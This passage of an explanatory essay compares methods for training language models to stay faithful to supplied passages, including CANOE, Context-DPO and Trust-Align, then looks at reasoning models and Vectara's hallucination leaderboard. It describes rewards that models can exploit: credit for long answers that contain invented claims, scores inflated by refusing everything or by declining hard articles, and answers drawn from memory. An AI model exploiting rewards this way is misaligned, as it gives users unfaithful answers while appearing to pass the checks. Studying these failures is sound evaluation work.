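| "Customers have 21 days and must keep the box." | 21 days | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
| "Customers have a limited time." | 21 days | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.30 |
| "Customers have 30 days." | 30 days | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.51 |

The point for the long answer discourages vague replies such as the third, but it doesn't discourage inventions. The second response earns full marks even though the policy never mentions the box, because a reader of that response can still find the 21 days. The reward checks whether a long answer preserves one fact from the passage, which is a much weaker condition than faithfulness.

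Even so, the models' long answers became more faithful. The next table compares versions of Llama 3 8B with GPT-4o. The first three rows give the percentage of answers that were right according to the passage or, for retrieved passages, the reference. The last three give the percentage of long answers in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statement.

| | Untuned | Context-DPO | CANOE | GPT-4o |
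|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, all three sets | 58.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| *FaithEval*, counterfactual passages | 52.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 44.8 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Simplified text (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Long answers to questions (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

Context-DPO hardly changed the long answers, and it made the model less likely to follow *FaithEval*'s counterfactual passages. Training on ConFiQA's edited facts evidently didn't carry over to that test's longer invented evidence. CANOE improved every score. Si and colleagues report that their 8-billion-weight model beat GPT-4o on average across all the tests, but its lead came from the tests with altered passages. GPT-4o scored higher on all three kinds of long answer and on ordinary retrieved passages,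 which most users would care about more.

A reduced version of the method that rewarded only short answers improved those answers but made the model's long answers worse. The model copied phrases from the passage even when a task called for full sentences, and GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 out of 100 before training to 23.5. The full method raised the rating to 79.7. The copying also made the faithfulness score meaningless, because the source easily supports a phrase taken from it.

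Replacing the false passages with true ones removed about a quarter of the gain on short answers and about three fifths of the gain on long ones. The larger loss on long answers may come from how the model earns the point for them. If a passage truthfully says that Super Mario comes from Japan, the model could write a useless long answer and still earn the point by remembering "Japan". With a false passage, the long answer has to contain the altered fact. But this can't be the only reason, because replacing the examples with several unrelated passages hurt the long answers nearly as much.

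All four kinds of training question have an answer in the passage, so CANOE never rewards abstention and may teach a model to answer when the passages give too little support. In one of the paper's examples, the untuned Qwen 2.5 7B was asked what Greeks say when they break plates, and it replied that the passages did not specify this. The trained version cited an episode of the sitcom *Three's Company* in which a character shouts "Opa!" after breaking plates. It suggested that Greeks might say this too, and added that people often use the phrase to express joy or approval. Si and colleagues count the first reply as a failure and the second as a success. A reader who only wants the answer would agree, but a sitcom is weak evidence of Greek custom, and the remark about joy and approval sounds like general knowledge.

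### Rewarding a refusal

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, included abstention in the reward. Their method, Trust-Align, also uses DPO, but its pairs cover five kinds of error: inaccurate answers, answers to questions the documents can't answer, refusals to answer questions the documents can answer, citations that don't support a statement, and redundant citations.

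The researchers collected about 10,000 questions with relevant documents, then varied the documents to make about 70,000 combinations. For unanswerable questions, they chose documents that were similar to the useful ones but didn't contain the answer. These are harder to recognize as unhelpful than the unrelated passages Neeman and colleagues used, and closer to the case of the shoe shop's policy and the question about postage.

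When the documents contained an answer, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response by joining the known correct claims with their citations. Otherwise, the preferred response was a refusal. To get realistic bad answers, Song and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets and collected about 41,000 of its faulty responses. The model answered an unanswerable question in 32% of these and refused an answerable one in 21%. They kept the worst half of each group, which left about 19,000 pairs.

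Counting only correct refusals would reward a model for refusing everything. Song and colleagues therefore compute one F1 score for refusals and another for answers, and average the two. In their test based on QAMPARI, a set of questions with several answers each, the documents contained answers to 295 of the 1,000 questions. A model that always refused would make the right decision 70.5% of the time, but its average would be only 0.41, because its F1 would be 0.83 for refusals and zero for answers. A model that always answered would average 0.23.

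They also changed how they score the answers' content. Suppose a good answer has four claims and the documents support only two of them. Under the usual recall score, a model that keeps to the documents gets 2/4, while one that fills in the rest from memory can get 4/4. The revised score counts only the two supported claims, so remembering the others doesn't raise it. It still doesn't distinguish between a model that read those two claims in the documents and one that remembered them.

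The overall Trust-Score is the average of three F1 scores, one each for the decision to answer, the content of answers and the citations. The table gives the percentage-point gains of Llama 3 8B with Trust-Align over FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources.

| | Trust-Score | Refusals | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | +12.6 | +23.9 | +22.1 |
| QAMPARI | +36.0 | +48.0 | +38.4 |
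| ELI5 | +17.7 | +45.8 | +5.6 |

Much of the gain in Trust-Score comes from refusals, which FRONT did not train for, so the improvement looks larger than it would against a method that did. Still, Trust-Align improved the decision to answer or refuse in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting could not replace training, because models told to keep to the documents tended to either refuse too much or answer too much.

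The training did this without altered passages, which Neeman and colleagues had needed in 2022 to make their models reliably abstain on unrelated passages. Rejected answers may have some of the same effect as altered passages, because they directly train the model not to answer from memory.

The scores for the content of answers were less impressive, rising for all nine models on QAMPARI but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. Song and colleagues blame the metric, since a model can improve its score by answering from memory. Refusing answerable questions could also lower these scores, because a refusal gets no credit for content. It is hard to tell which explanation matters more from the number of models that improved.

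### What these rewards cost

A model that learns to prefer a supplied passage might do worse when it has none. Bi and colleagues checked this with TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. After Context-DPO, Llama 2 and Mistral were 1.2 and 2.0 points less likely to choose the true answer, while Llama 3 and Qwen2 improved slightly. Si and colleagues gave their models *FaithEval*'s science questions without passages and found little change. Both results are reassuring but narrow, because the tests had fixed options, and a model can pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it unaided. Lee and colleagues, and Uzunoglu and colleagues, did find that models tuned on relevant documents did worse when given none.

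A more serious problem is that these rewards directly train models to accept false passages more readily. In each of Context-DPO's pairs, the rejected answer is the true one. CANOE's rise from 52.0% to 74.6% on counterfactual passages would count as a loss by the standard of *ClashEval*. Accepting false passages matters little when a shop's system answers from the shop's own policy, but it matters more when a system reads the open web.

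Neither reward gives a model credit for reporting the passage's claim and warning that it seems wrong. Under CANOE, a model could lose a point if a warning in its long answer led it back to the true answer. A developer who wants such warnings would have to reward them separately, and could check for them automatically by using passages with known errors. Trust-Align avoids training on false passages, but it gives a model no practice in following a document that contradicts its memory.

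### Reasoning training

Since late 2024, developers have released many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Training typically rewards them for correct final answers to problems that a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding. CANOE uses the same basic method, but the correct answer is always the one in the supplied passage.

An ordinary reward for correctness doesn't depend on where the answer came from. If a document and the model's memory agree, an answer from either gets the reward. If the document lacks the answer, the reward favors guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized. But training on mathematics problems encourages close reading, because the model can't recall a particular problem's numbers from memory, and misreading one usually leads to a wrong result. So it isn't clear in advance whether reasoning training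 should help or harm faithfulness.

The most useful evidence comes from two comparisons in Si and colleagues' tests. The first compares V3 with the reasoning model R1, both of which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. The second compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The measures are the same as in the earlier table, in percent.

| | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same, with reasoning |
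|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.6 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| *FaithEval*, counterfactual | 51.0 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 55.2 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| News summaries | 82.8 | 80.3 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| Simplified text | 85.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| Long answers to questions | 71.0 | 73.5 | 68.3 | 72.2 |

Both reasoning versions did better on every test with short answers, including those where the passage was false. This goes against the plausible worry that a model given time to think will reason its way to rejecting what the document says. However, GPT-5.2 may have done something like this with Sun and colleagues' absurd passages, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the model or on how the task asks for an answer.

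For long answers, the results were mixed. R1's summaries and simplified texts were slightly less faithful than V3's, while its answers to questions were slightly more faithful. Claude's scores changed little with reasoning, except on questions, where they rose by about four points. The Claude comparison is the cleaner test of reasoning at the time of answering because it uses the same model with and without reasoning. It can't show the effect of reasoning training, since both sets of scores come from after that training. R1 and V3 differ in whether their training included reasoning, but their training also differs in other ways.

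### Vectara's leaderboard

Reasoning models look worse than other models on the best-known leaderboard for faithfulness in summaries, which Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Each model summarizes articles that the company keeps private. The prompt includes the instructions "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge", and limits each summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

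By 2025, the original set of 1,000 articles no longer separated the best models. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, at 0.8%, a difference of about one summary. Not all reasoning models did this well. Earlier in 2025, Vectara had reported a hallucination rate of about 14.3% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 3.9% for V3. Because R1 and V3 share a base model, this gap is the leaderboard's strongest sign that reasoning training can make summaries less faithful. The gap was only 2.5 points for the two models' news summaries in the earlier table, which a different checker graded.

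In late 2025, Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, including a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Hallucination rates rose sharply, as the company had intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and DeepSeek V3.2's was slightly higher. Gemini 3 Pro, a new reasoning model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 all exceeded 10%.

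These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro differ in size, age and training as well as in how much they reason. R1 and V3.2 come from the same company, but V3.2 is a much later model. The results on the new set show that strong reasoning doesn't guarantee faithful summaries, but not that reasoning training caused the errors.

Summary length may explain some of the gap. If each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of lacking support, a summary with 5 claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and one with 15 claims has a 14.0% chance. Two models with the same error rate per claim could therefore have summary-level rates that differ by a factor of nearly three. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries alongside its rate, but does not adjust the rate for length.

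Refusals can also distort the ranking, because the rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize. Suppose a model would invent something in 8 of 100 summaries, but declines to summarize 5 of those 8 articles. Its rate is then 3/95, or 3.2%, which would put it ahead of Flash-Lite. The published list of the top 25 models requires an answer rate of at least 95%, which this model just meets.

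Another possibility is that reasoning models draw more conclusions from what they read. If an article gives a company's revenue for two years, a model might write that revenue grew by 12%. A careful reader could accept this as supported, as Rashkin and colleagues accept an age worked out from two dates. But the prompt forbids such inferences, and a detector may fail to verify the arithmetic. Some of the measured hallucinations could therefore be sound inferences, though a user who asked only for what the text states could still reasonably object to them.

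The detector's accuracy is also in doubt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by the company's own researchers, acknowledges that detection models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. The researchers developed an alternative called FaithJudge, in which a language model reads several human-labeled summaries of an article before judging a new summary of it. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), this method agrees much better with human labels. It gave a 2025 version of R1 a hallucination rate of 9.78% and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, a rate of 15.85%. A reasoning model can therefore score much better than a non-reasoning one when the judge and the articles are different.

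HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* also ranks a reasoning model first. Among 37 models, including 15 reasoning models and 20 general-purpose ones, GPT-5 came first in its thinking mode and second when the amount of reasoning was set automatically. The ranking covers factual errors as well as consistency with the context, so a model could do well partly through better knowledge. On the second version of FACTS Grounding, which does supply a document, reasoning models came both first and last.

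In these results, the effect of reasoning training seems to depend on what the training rewards and what the test measures. Reasoning probably helps a model find an answer in a passage because the model can reread the text and combine separate facts. But a reward for the final answer does little to discourage extra, unsupported sentences that aren't checked. This would explain why short answers improved while summaries did not, and why R1's summaries got worse. Training the same model with and without a penalty for unsupported claims in its long answers would test this directly.

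### Developers' figures for 2026 models

The reasoning models in these comparisons date from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon may behave differently. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with abilities such as computer use, software engineering and mathematics, which do not directly measure faithfulness.

OpenAI also published a hallucination rate for Astra in September 2026 and revised it within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the rate from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its "best estimate of available model performance", and it continued to revise the hallucination rate afterwards.

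Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's both before and after the change, so the improvement over the earlier model is more believable than either exact figure. Whether faithfulness improved depends on what the test measures. A model can make fewer false statements about the world because it recalls more facts or guesses less often, but neither change would necessarily stop it from giving an unfaithful answer, such as telling the shoe shop's customer to keep the box.
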